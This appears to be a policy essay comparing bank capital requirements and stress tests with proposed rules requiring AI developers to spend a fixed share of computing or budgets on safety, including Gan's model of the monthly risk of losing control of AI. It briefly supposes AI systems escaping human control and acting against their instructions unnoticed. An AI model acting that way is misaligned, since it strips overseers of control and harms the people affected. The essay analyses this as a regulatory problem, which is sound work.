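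A spending floor has the advantage of working without a lawsuit. Liability changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects victims to identify it, prove their case and collect. After a catastrophe on the scale that worries advocates of safety spending, there may be no functioning court to hear the case. Liability gives a developer that expects this no reason to take care, whatever its assets, but a regulator can enforce a spending rule beforehand.

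For smaller accidents, a spending floor would operate alongside liability. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied this combination under a negligence rule when firms are unsure how much care a court will expect. This uncertainty is greatest for new technologies (their example is genetic engineering) and can lead a firm to take too much care or too little. A safety standard set in advance can correct some of this. They found that the standard should be lower when combined with liability than when used alone, because liability already gives firms some incentive to take care. Their model leaves out bankruptcy, so the argument for a lower floor is weaker when an accident could cost more than the developer has.

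The effect of a safety minimum also depends on which companies it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a low minimum can make AI less safe if it applies only to the companies that adapt the system. Without the rule, the original developer invests in safety because it receives a share of the revenue that a safer product earns. With the rule, it knows the adapters will have to reach the minimum anyway, so it can leave the work to them. In one numerical example with three uses, the rule made two of them less safe. Applying suitable minimums to both groups avoided this and improved safety.

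Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfiring in a model with competing adapters and different assumptions about the cost of safety. Minimum safety levels for either the original developer or the adapters increased investment, although strict ones lowered profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also found that, even without a risk of bankruptcy, the developer may spend too little on safety because the adapters keep part of the benefit.

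Both models concern a minimum level of safety, so neither shows that a minimum level of spending would work. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The backfiring result is still useful to someone drafting a safety share, because it suggests that regulating only the companies that adapt AI models could backfire. The usual proposals for a safety share target frontier developers instead.

### Why bank owners may prefer a bad gamble

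Like the owners of a judgment-proof company, a bank's owners can lose no more than their stake. In this example, the bank with assets of 100, deposits of 90 and equity of 10 pays no interest on deposits and can choose between two investments. The safe one will be worth 102 for certain. The risky one has an even chance of being worth 120 or 75, an average of 97.5.

The owners prefer the risky investment even though it is worse on average. The safe one leaves them 12 after repaying depositors, while the risky one leaves them either 30 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 15. If the risky investment fails, depositors or their insurer lose 15.

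Now suppose a capital requirement makes the owners supply 20, with deposits of 80. The safe investment leaves them with 22. The risky one gives them an even chance of 40 or nothing, worth 20 on average. They choose the safe one because they would now bear more of the loss. This is the banking version of Pitchford's result and the main incentive argument for capital requirements.

Deposit insurance is part of the reason the rule is necessary. Uninsured depositors who knew about the gamble would lend the first bank 90 only if they were promised 105 if it succeeded, to make up for receiving only 75 if it failed. The owners would then expect 7.5 from the gamble and 12 from the safe investment, so they would choose the safe investment. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for more. Unless the insurer charges the bank for its extra risk, the owners keep the gains and pass on part of the losses.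 Removing the insurance wouldn't necessarily solve the problem because, as Shavell notes, depositors usually don't know how likely a bank is to fail.

People who might be harmed by an AI accident are in a similar position to an insurer that charges no premium. They bear any losses the developer can't pay for, and most of them have no contract through which to charge it for the risk. A capital requirement could therefore improve a developer's incentives for the same reason it improves a bank's, if the developer's owners supplied enough equity to cover a meaningful share of the possible harm.

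### When capital rules can increase risk

Some economists have found that capital requirements can encourage the risk-taking they are supposed to prevent. One reason is that a simple ratio limits how much a bank borrows but not what it buys. Suppose a bank's assets earn 5 percent and it pays 3 percent on deposits. With assets of 100 and equity of 10, it makes 2.3, a 23 percent return for its owners. With equity of 20, it makes 2.6, a return of only 13 percent. To get back to 23 percent, it needs assets that earn 7 percent, and those will usually be riskier. The bank can now survive a loss twice as large, but if its new assets are more than twice as volatile, it may be more likely to fail.

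Kim and Santomero's *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation* (1988) concluded that simple capital ratios are an ineffective way to limit the risk of insolvency. It proposed risk weights as the remedy and derived the theoretically correct ones. Levonian and Kendall's *A Contingent Claim Analysis of Risk-Based Capital Standards for Banks* reports that, with suitable weights, a regulator can keep the probability of failure below any level it chooses. The objection therefore applies much more to unweighted or badly weighted ratios than to capital requirements in general.

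Risk weights are hard to set correctly, however. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1992 that if the weights don't match the risks as markets price them, a bank has a reason to hold more of the assets whose weights are too low, and the rule can make failure more likely. Rochet also argued for a minimum amount of capital regardless of the bank's size, because owners with little left to lose may seek out risk even when the weights are correct.

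A safety share, which also does not vary with risk, could have a similar effect. A developer could try to recover the cost of its mandatory safety work by putting the rest of its budget into more profitable and more dangerous projects. It would become safer overall only if the safety work reduced risk by more than those projects added.

The other mechanism works through future profits. When a bank fails, its owners lose their equity and the profits the bank would have earned in later years, which economists call its franchise value. Both give the owners a reason to be careful. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) found that a capital requirement increases equity but reduces franchise value, because equity is an expensive source of funding. Suppose a bank has equity of 10 and a franchise value of 8, so its owners have 18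 to lose. If a new rule raises equity to 12 and lowers franchise value to 7, they have 19 to lose and more reason to be careful. If franchise value instead drops to 5, they have only 17 to lose, and gambling becomes more attractive.

In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a capital requirement can make banks behave prudently, but using it alone is wasteful. They recommend adding a limit on the interest that banks can offer depositors. When banks can't outbid each other for deposits, they earn more and have more to lose by failing.

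An AI developer's owners also have future profits to lose if an accident ruins the company. A safety share would reduce those profits, as a capital requirement would, but it wouldn't add equity that the owners could also lose. Unless the safety work also helps the business, a safety share therefore weakens the owners' financial reason to avoid a ruinous accident, and it reduces the risk of one only if the precautions it pays for more than offset the weaker incentive.

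## Setting the level of each requirement

Bank regulators set a capital ratio by comparing two costs. Banking crises happen more often and do more damage when banks have too little capital. But requiring too much raises banks' funding costs and the rates they charge, so households and firms borrow and invest less. The best ratio is the one at which one more percentage point would cost as much in lost investment as it saves in crises. Economists disagree about both costs but have data on them. No published figure for the share AI developers should spend on safety is based on a similar calculation.

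### How to derive a capital ratio

The calculation needs three estimates. The first is the rough chance of a crisis at each capital ratio, based on how often that much capital would have run out given the losses banks recorded in past crises. The second is the cost of a crisis, based on the output that countries lost in those crises. The third is the output lost by requiring more equity, which an economic model calculates from data on how much more banks then charge for loans.

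Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 3 percent a year when banks have capital of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, and every 2 extra percentage points of capital halve that chance. A crisis costs 20 percent of one year's GDP. Each extra percentage point of capital makes loans more expensive, which costs 0.05 percent of GDP a year.

| Capital ratio | Chance of a crisis each year | Expected cost of crises (% of GDP a year) | Cost of more expensive loans (% of GDP a year) | Total |
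|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 12% | 0.75% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 14% | 0.38% | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 16% | 0.19% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The best capital ratio is about 12 percent. It rises to about 14 percent if a crisis costs twice as much or if the effect on lending is half as large. It falls to about 10 percent if a reform halves the cost of a crisis, perhaps by making it possible to close a big bank without harming others. Two economists who use the same method can therefore differ by several percentage points because they disagree about one input.

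The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how its Financial Policy Committee set the level of capital for British banks. In 2015 the committee settled on tier 1 capital of about 14 percent of risk-weighted assets for the banking system as a whole. Other estimates of the best level were higher, some much higher. The committee went lower largely because it expected the reforms after the 2008 crisis to work. Regulators had new powers to wind up failing banks, supervision had improved, and large banks had to separate their retail business from their riskier activities. The committee also planned to raise the countercyclical buffer when risks grew. Without those judgements, its figure would have been materially higher.

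In December 2025 the committee lowered the benchmark to about 13 percent. It reached this figure by taking 11 percent as the best level and adding 2 points for risks that the risk weights miss or measure badly. (The committee also says that 13 percent of tier 1 capital corresponds to a CET1 ratio of about 11 percent. The two 11s measure different things.)

The committee cites three developments in support of the cut. Some banks have become less important to the financial system, so they need smaller buffers. New rules from January 2027 will measure risk better, which lets regulators remove about half a percentage point of extra requirements. Banks' average risk weights have also fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016.

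The fall in risk weights is a weaker reason to lower the capital ratio than it seems, because it already reduces required capital at an unchanged ratio. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 40 percent. At a 14 percent ratio, it needs capital of 5.6. If its average weight drops to 32.5 percent, it needs only 4.6, and lowering the ratio to 13 percent reduces that to 4.2. The Bank of England estimates that lower weights had already cut the capital implied by the old benchmark for British banks by about £60 billion. That reduction is appropriate if the banks' assets really became safer, but if banks partly moved into assets whose weights are too low, their required capital is already too low and a lower ratio reduces it further.

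Some of the committee's other evidence supports more capital. The gap between what banks pay for equity and what they pay for debt has narrowed, so capital may cost the economy less than it did in 2015. Risks from government debt around the world have grown, although British households and businesses owe less. The committee estimates that 13 percent is towards the low end of the range likely to maximise long-run growth, and warns that a materially lower level could significantly reduce expected GDP.

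### The American dispute

US regulators have moved in both directions on capital requirements within three years. A 2023 proposal would have raised required capital by an estimated 16 percent for the banks it covered, and a 2024 version would have raised required CET1 by 9 percent for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 9 percent increase would raise a requirement of 10 to 10.9.

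In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed cuts to bank capital requirements. According to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), the board acted because almost two decades had passed since the 2008 crisis and parts of the rules written after it might need recalibration. One of the three proposals would apply the last parts of Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, to the largest banks. Another would change the requirements for ordinary lending at most other banks, and the third would change how regulators calculate the surcharge on systemically important banks.

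*Courting Crisis* (Kress et al., 2026), a post that argues against the cuts, reports the agencies' estimates that the largest banks would need 4.8 percent less capital, large regional banks 5.2 percent less, and banks with assets under $100 billion 7.8 percent less. For the largest banks, the reduction would be nearly $88 billion, which would lower CET1 across the system from 13.4 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 12.9 percent.

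The agencies say 12.9 percent is within the optimal range. Kress and colleagues reply that the studies the agencies cite include estimates as high as 31 percent, and that most credible recent work supports a level well above 12.9 percent. They add that the agencies give no principled reason for choosing a level below the middle of the range.

They also object that the agencies' estimate assumes banks won't change their balance sheets in response. In practice, banks given a lower requirement pay out some of the capital to shareholders (the largest US banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026) and shift towards assets with low risk weights. Their other main objection is to the surcharge proposal, which would reduce the weight given to short-term wholesale funding (money borrowed from other financial firms that can be withdrawn within days) from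 roughly 30 percent of the calculation to 20 percent. Yet since 2016 banks' use of this funding has grown from about 30 percent of risk-weighted assets to 40 percent.

The post points out that US banks greatly increased their capital between 2009 and 2016 while expanding their lending. This shows that banks can add a lot of capital without lending less. But the economy was recovering in those years and lending would probably have grown anyway, so the evidence doesn't show how much banks would have lent with a lower requirement.

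Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected the board to finalise the bank capital rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The board has scheduled its vote for December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

A swing from a 16 percent increase to a 4.8 percent cut is too big to come only from new evidence about crises, and a change of officials presumably explains much of it. So calibration doesn't keep politics out, but it does let anyone who thinks 12.9 percent is too low name the assumption they reject, such as the cost of a crisis or the way banks respond, and produce data on it.

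### The published safety shares and the reasons for them

Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and "ethical use", because the risks are serious and little research was then going into reducing them. Those are good reasons for developers to spend more than they did, but they would support a quarter or a half equally well. Because the third includes ethical use, a developer could also count a good deal of work unrelated to catastrophes toward it.

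In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and it announced a new team to do the work. OpenAI chose the figure itself and published no calculation behind it. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Later that year it said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was still honouring it. That definition was so broad that nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping the commitment.

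The words "secured to date" fix the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while its total kept growing. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be just over 1 percent of the 2027 amount. A legal requirement with the same wording would also shrink as a share of a growing developer's computing power.

The AI Futures Project discusses in more detail how a number could be set, although it calls its proposals tentative. It would start with a floor of 5 percent of computing power, which it chose because little harm would follow even if developers spent all of it on making models more capable. Developers would have to publish the results of the work. Once the requirement seemed to be producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the floor to about 25 percent.

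That 25 percent safety floor comes with a second rule that would reserve 70 percent of computing power for outside customers, leaving 5 percent for research on stronger models. The main aim is to slow that research, and the safety floor gives developers something useful to do with part of the computing power they can no longer use for it. Adopting the 25 percent floor without the 70 percent rule would be a very different policy.

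A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 also sets the requirement at 25 percent, to apply once a developer's models pass a capability threshold, and bases the number on the costs of nuclear plants. The comparison at least uses an industry that takes catastrophic accidents seriously. But nuclear operators' safety costs result from regulators' requirements for the design and operation of each plant, not from a rule that they spend a fixed share of their costs on safety. Spending a similar share of an AI budget would not by itself produce the same level of safety.

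These shares have different denominators, but they can be compared using Gan's split of 50 percent for research on stronger models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If the one-third rule applied to computing power instead of money, a developer that took the extra safety computing from its capability research would use about 18 percent of all its computing power for safety. A developer that took it from customers would use 25 percent. Safety would also get 25 percent of all computing power under the AI Futures Project's full proposal, but that would be 83 percent of research computing (25 out of 30).

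As far as anyone can tell, all of these are well above current practice. Gan cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, indicating that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026.

The lack of a derivation will matter most after a spending share becomes law. If developers lobbied to cut a 25 percent floor to 15 percent, its defenders could say that the risks are large, but they could not make a case like the one in Kress and colleagues' post, because no studies estimate how much harm the cut would do.

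### What a larger share achieves in Gan's model

Gan's model comes closest to filling that gap. It covers 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan compares the starting split of computing with policies that move more of it into safety.

Gan's formula for the hazard, the monthly chance of losing control of AI, is:

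hazard = (risk from using models at the current level + risk from advancing to the next) × e^(−*S*).

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risk from use and risk from advancing by the same proportion. Risk from use accumulates every month, so slower progress means more of it at each level of capability. Risk from advancing comes with each gain in capability, however fast the developer makes it.

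At the starting 5 percent share, safety research adds about 0.086 to *S* each month. After eight months, *S* has reached 0.69, and the hazard is half what it would have been at the same capability without that knowledge. If the share is *s* instead, the monthly addition changes by a factor of

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

The first half stands for things developers learn without dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use. The square root means that developers learn less from each extra unit of computing than from the one before. Nearly tripling the share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, makes the factor 1.36. Knowledge then grows 36 percent faster and halves the hazard in about six months instead of eight.

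Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, *H*, and calculates the probability of a catastrophe as 1 − e^(−*H*). The starting split gives an *H* of 1.39 and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, while a constant 14.8 percent share gives an *H* of 0.86 and a 58 percent probability.

Changing the share over time works better for the same loss to customers. In the best schedule Gan found with research on stronger models left at 50 percent, the developer starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. That lowers *H* to 0.71 and the probability to 51 percent. Early safety work protects for longer and takes less from customers, because models are weaker then and there is less computing power to divide. A simpler schedule, with about 26 percent for safety over the first 30 percent of the capability scale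 and 5 percent afterwards, gives a probability of 52 percent.

Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25 percent, which the same kind of schedule reduces to 14 percent. *H* falls by about 49 percent in both cases, so this is the same finding at a lower starting risk.

Gan's best schedule falls over time, while the AI Futures Project's floor starts at 5 percent and rises. They differ because they make different assumptions about enforcement. In Gan's model, the regulator sees how the developer uses every chip and can enforce any split, so waiting has no benefit. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and it wants to see what developers do with a small share before requiring a large one. If a regulator can't yet check the spending, the rising floor is safer, but it gives up some of the protection from early research.

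### Who gives up the computing power

A rule that sets only the share of computing power for safety lets the developer decide what to cut. In Gan's model, moving a percentage point of computing power to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than moving it from serving customers, because new capabilities arrive later and safety knowledge has more time to build up. But customers also wait longer for better models. Halving the share for capability research would delay the end of the 18 months by about four months.

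Whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends on the developer. In the main case, it should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the total once the capability research is finished. But if a developer already devotes more than about 64 percent to capability research, it should come from that research, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan finds in Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. But the figure is high enough that a drafter should consider limiting capability research directly,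 since a developer given the choice might make its customers wait instead.

### Where Gan's figures come from

Gan writes that the numbers show what certain judgments imply and that "they are not estimates". No one could have estimated them from accidents, because the accident in question has never happened. The results depend on these assumptions:

- The 75 percent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent.
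- The effectiveness of safety research comes from the same example, which supposes that strict risk assessments could bring the 75 percent down to about 40. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to the 0.086 a month. So the benefit of safety research comes from a guess about a different policy.
- Gan assumes that half of learning needs no dedicated computing. If nine-tenths needed none, the formula implies that a 14.8 percent share would speed up learning by only 7 percent, instead of 36.
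- What developers learn depends on the share of computing power and not on the amount, so a constant share teaches them no more per month as their computing power grows. This is one reason the best schedule starts high.
- In the main case, knowledge never goes out of date as models change, and the danger ends when the 18 months do.

Gan varies many of these assumptions, mostly to see whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. The answer stays the same when the starting risk changes, but it reverses under other plausible assumptions, including some about how quickly extra services lose their value to customers.

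The model also doesn't determine what the share should be. The Bank of England's method weighs the benefit of capital against its cost to find the level where they balance. Gan instead limits customers' loss of service to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and looks for the policy that lowers risk the most within that limit. The 11.5 percent is a policy setting, and other settings give other shares, as the table shows for policies in which customers give up all the extra computing power.

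| Services customers give up | Constant safety share | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, best schedule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | about 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | about 46% | 31% | 30% |

In the capital example, total cost starts to rise again above 12 percent. Here the risk keeps falling as the share rises, and the table gives no stopping point.

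### What a regulator would have to measure

To find a stopping point, a regulator would have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe and compare it with what customers lose. The 11.5 percent is worth about 2.1 months of average services. If it lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, it is worthwhile as long as a catastrophe would do more harm than losing about nine months of those services. The break-even point is about 19 months if the risk starts at 25 percent, and about seven years in another case Gan reports, where the risk falls from 5 to 2.6 percent.

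A permanent loss of human control would surely be worse than losing seven years of one company's services. For that kind of harm, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether extra safety spending cuts the hazard by something like half, and less on the starting risk or the exact cost of computing power. A share well above 15 percent would be easy to justify if the spending is that effective, but even 5 percent would be a waste if it does almost nothing.

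That effect is the hardest quantity to measure. Banking regulators can study many crises in many countries and compare banks that entered them with different amounts of capital. AI regulators would need to measure something more frequent than catastrophes, such as how often models in real use act against their instructions without anyone noticing in time. They would have to show that this measure improves when developers spend more on safety, and then that it is related to catastrophic risk. That last step would remain partly a matter of judgment.

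Simply comparing developers that spend different amounts on safety would be misleading, because a company that spends more may also be building more dangerous models, or may find more problems because it looks harder. A regulator could get better evidence by raising the minimum spending requirement for different developers at different times and comparing the outcomes. But with only a handful of frontier developers, the results would be rough, and models might change too much in the meantime for the results to apply.

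Developers would also have to report safety spending using a common definition. OpenAI's 20 percent, Anthropic's 6 percent and the one-third proposal each measure different work as a share of a different total, so nobody could currently plot spending against results.

One quantity is easier to start on, which is how much safety research also speeds up capabilities. Gan tests how well a constant share would do if the regulator had to choose it before knowing how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the chosen share came within 0.28 percentage points of the best one available with full knowledge. When it can, and customers can use all the computing power that the end of capability research frees, the shortfall is as much as 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent setting. Learning in advance whether the effect exists would remove that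 shortfall, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. (This is about choosing the best split for a given sacrifice by customers. How large a sacrifice to ask for still depends on how well safety research works.)

The AI Futures Project suggests a way to collect the data. Instead of requiring developers to publish their safety work, auditors would estimate how much a developer could gain by using any capability insights from that work in its best models, and the government would adjust the spending floor accordingly. Auditors could start while the floor was still at 5 percent.

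## Testing whether the required capital is enough, and whether spending can be tested the same way

A stress test checks a bank's capital against a particular crisis. The regulator estimates how much the bank's actual assets would lose in a hypothetical recession and subtracts that loss from the bank's equity. The result is an amount of money, and if that amount is too low, the regulator can require the bank to raise more capital.

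### A stress test of the example bank

The example bank holds 20 in Treasury bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in corporate loans. It has equity of 10, which gives it a CET1 ratio of 16.7 percent. Suppose it is large enough for the Federal Reserve to test.

The test starts with a scenario, such as a recession with 10 percent unemployment. Loss models then estimate how much of each type of loan the bank would lose. For corporate loans, a model can multiply the chance of default by the share of the loan the bank would not recover. If 18 percent of borrowers default and the bank loses half of what they owe, the loss rate is 9 percent, which was the average for business loans in the Fed's 2026 test. The rate for first mortgages was 1.5 percent. At those rates, the example bank loses 3.6 on corporate loans and 0.6 on mortgages, or 4.2 in total.

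The bank also keeps earning money during the recession. In the 2026 test, revenue minus running costs came to 3 percent of assets over nine quarters, so the example bank earns 3 and ends with equity of 8.8, ignoring tax. If the losses come early, its equity falls below 8.8 before recovering. The table assumes that the bank loses 0.9 a quarter in the first year and 0.12 a quarter afterwards, and earns the same amount each quarter. Risk-weighted assets stay at 60, because the Fed assumes that banks' assets barely change.

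| Quarter | Losses so far | Earnings so far | Equity | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 12.9% |
| 6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 13.6% |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 14.7% |

The lowest point is 3.8 percentage points below the start. The bank's stress capital buffer is that drop plus one year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. If the bank plans to pay dividends of 0.3, which is 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.3 percent. It then needs a ratio of 12.3 percent instead of 10.5 percent, and it has 16.7 percent.

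Suppose the bank had sold its Treasury bonds and lent the 20 to companies before the test. Its capital ratio would start at 12.5 percent and, with more loans to lose money on, would drop by 4.8 points. With the same dividends it would need 13.1 percent, so it would be short of capital even though its size and equity were unchanged.

### The June 2026 test

The Federal Reserve tested 32 large banks in June 2026. In its scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent and economic output falls by 4.6 percent. House prices drop by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent.

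According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the banks lose $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans.

| Type of loan | Projected loss ($ billions) | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203 | 17.1% |
| Business loans | 158 | 9.0% |
| Commercial property in the US | 77 | 8.8% |
| Other consumer loans, such as car and student loans | 54 | 7.3% |
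| Mortgages and home equity loans in the US | 28 | 1.5% for first mortgages, 3.2% for the rest |
| Other loans | 105 | 3.8% |

The banks' combined CET1 ratio drops from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter, then recovers to 12.7 percent by the ninth. Since the banks have about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the 1.6-point drop equals roughly $200 billion. That is much less than $708 billion because the banks also earn $719 billion, after running costs, over the nine quarters.

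Earnings matter just as much for individual banks. Synchrony, which mostly lends through credit cards, has the highest loan loss rate of the 32 banks, at 20.7 percent, but its capital ratio only drops from 12.6 to 12.5 percent because card lending brings in so much interest. First Citizens has a loss rate of 8.6 percent, but its earnings cover less than half its losses, and its ratio drops from 11.2 to 6.7 percent. Every bank stays above the 4.5 percent minimum.

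The combined drop was smaller than in other recent tests. The Federal Reserve explains that higher projected interest income more than offset larger loan losses and smaller gains on securities than in 2025. Part of that income came from loan growth of around 10 percent in 2025. The smaller drop therefore depends on a forecast that banks will keep earning well in a deep recession, and doesn't mean they had become safer.

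The scenario may also have been easier. *DFAST 2026 softens again, but SCB freeze blocks capital gains* describes it as broadly gentler than the one for 2025, in which output fell by 7.8 percent. The Fed called the two similar in severity, and the larger falls in share and commercial property prices in the 2026 version give that view some support. The 2026 results don't affect any bank's requirement because the Fed has frozen buffers until 2027, when it plans to use models revised after public comment. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and the board's former vice chair for supervision, dissented because the freeze keeps buffers at outdated levels (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

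### The September 2026 reforms

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it was setting binding requirements with models and scenarios that the public couldn't examine. The board finalised reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Every year, the Fed will invite comment on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. It will also average each bank's last two results when setting its buffer. If a bank's capital ratio drops by 2.8 percentage points in one test and 4.4 in the next, the buffer will reflect a drop of 3.6.

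The Fed will start averaging stress test results in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

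One reason to publish the models is that the buffer limits what a bank can pay its shareholders, so the bank has a fair claim to see how the regulator calculates it. Another is that outsiders may find mistakes. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group writing jointly with other trade associations, welcomed the extra transparency and the chance to comment.

Barr cast the only vote against the reforms. In a speech the year before, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the banks would have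 had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually stopped this practice.

The banks managed that without seeing the full models, which suggests that secrecy never fully protected the test. Publishing the models would still help banks find specific assets whose risks the models underestimate. Banks would also have time to adjust to the draft scenarios. Under the timetable that Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) described when the Fed proposed the reforms, those scenarios come out by October 15, and the 2026 test used banks' capital at the end of December. On that schedule, a bank would have about 11 weeks to change its balance sheet.

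In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) raises objections besides gaming. Banks will complain about models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about models that understate them, so public comment could gradually weaken the test. Banks may also neglect their own risk models, and many may crowd into whichever assets the Fed's models favour. Barr calculated that the proposed loss models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the Fed's proposal, a change to the revenue model would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates.

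Barr's alternative was to set buffers by a fixed rule, keeping them high enough that total capital stayed the same, and to use stress tests to find weaknesses. The Fed could then keep its models private and try several scenarios a year. Barr admits that requirements would be less closely matched to each bank's risks. I don't expect evidence to settle this argument soon, because the Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much.

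### Banks that failed with good ratios

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a CET1 ratio of 12.05 percent at the end of 2022, when it needed 7 percent. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so losses on those bonds don't reduce its CET1. By the end of 2022, these losses were about $15 billion, against shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. The bank was also small enough that it could leave losses on its other bonds out of its regulatory capital.

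On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new equity. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. More than nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The government chose to protect all deposits, and the FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

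The Fed had not yet included Silicon Valley Bank in its stress test, but including it might not have helped. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, as they usually do in a recession, and falling rates make bonds more valuable. A bank with the same bonds would have looked healthier under that scenario. The Fed has also run exploratory scenarios, including one that combines recession with high inflation, but these don't set capital requirements.

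Credit Suisse's capital was not obviously overstated in the same way. The bank reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, and its liquid assets were well above the required level. But after years of scandals and losses, customers had withdrawn about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year. On March 15, 2023, the Swiss authorities said that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, they arranged its sale to UBS for 3 billion francs, although its accounts showed roughly 45 billion of equity.

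A run can also create the losses that depositors fear. Suppose customers of the example bank withdraw 60 of their 90. The bank sells its Treasury bonds for 20 and must raise the other 40 by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell loans worth 50, and the loss of 10 wipes out its equity. More equity would make customers less nervous and absorb a larger loss, but no realistic capital ratio lets a bank repay most of its deposits within days. Central bank lending, deposit insurance and liquidity rules exist to deal with runs.

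### When the risk weights are wrong

A ratio can also mislead because its denominator is too small. Before the 2008 crisis, US rules gave mortgages a weight of 50 percent but top-rated securities made from mortgages only 20 percent. At an 8 percent requirement, a bank needed $4 of capital for $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 if it exchanged them for top-rated mortgage securities, although both depended on homeowners making their payments.

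European rules gave government bonds from euro countries a risk weight of zero, so banks needed no capital for the risk of default on Greek bonds. Greece's 2012 restructuring cut the face value of privately held bonds by more than half. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which owned Greek bonds, had passed the European stress test in July 2011 with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario. By October that year, it could no longer borrow enough in the markets, and governments had to break it up.

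In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared capital ratios at about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis. The simple leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted ratio did. This supports using both ratios, though a single crisis is limited evidence about which will work better in the next.

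### Capital and the history of banking crises

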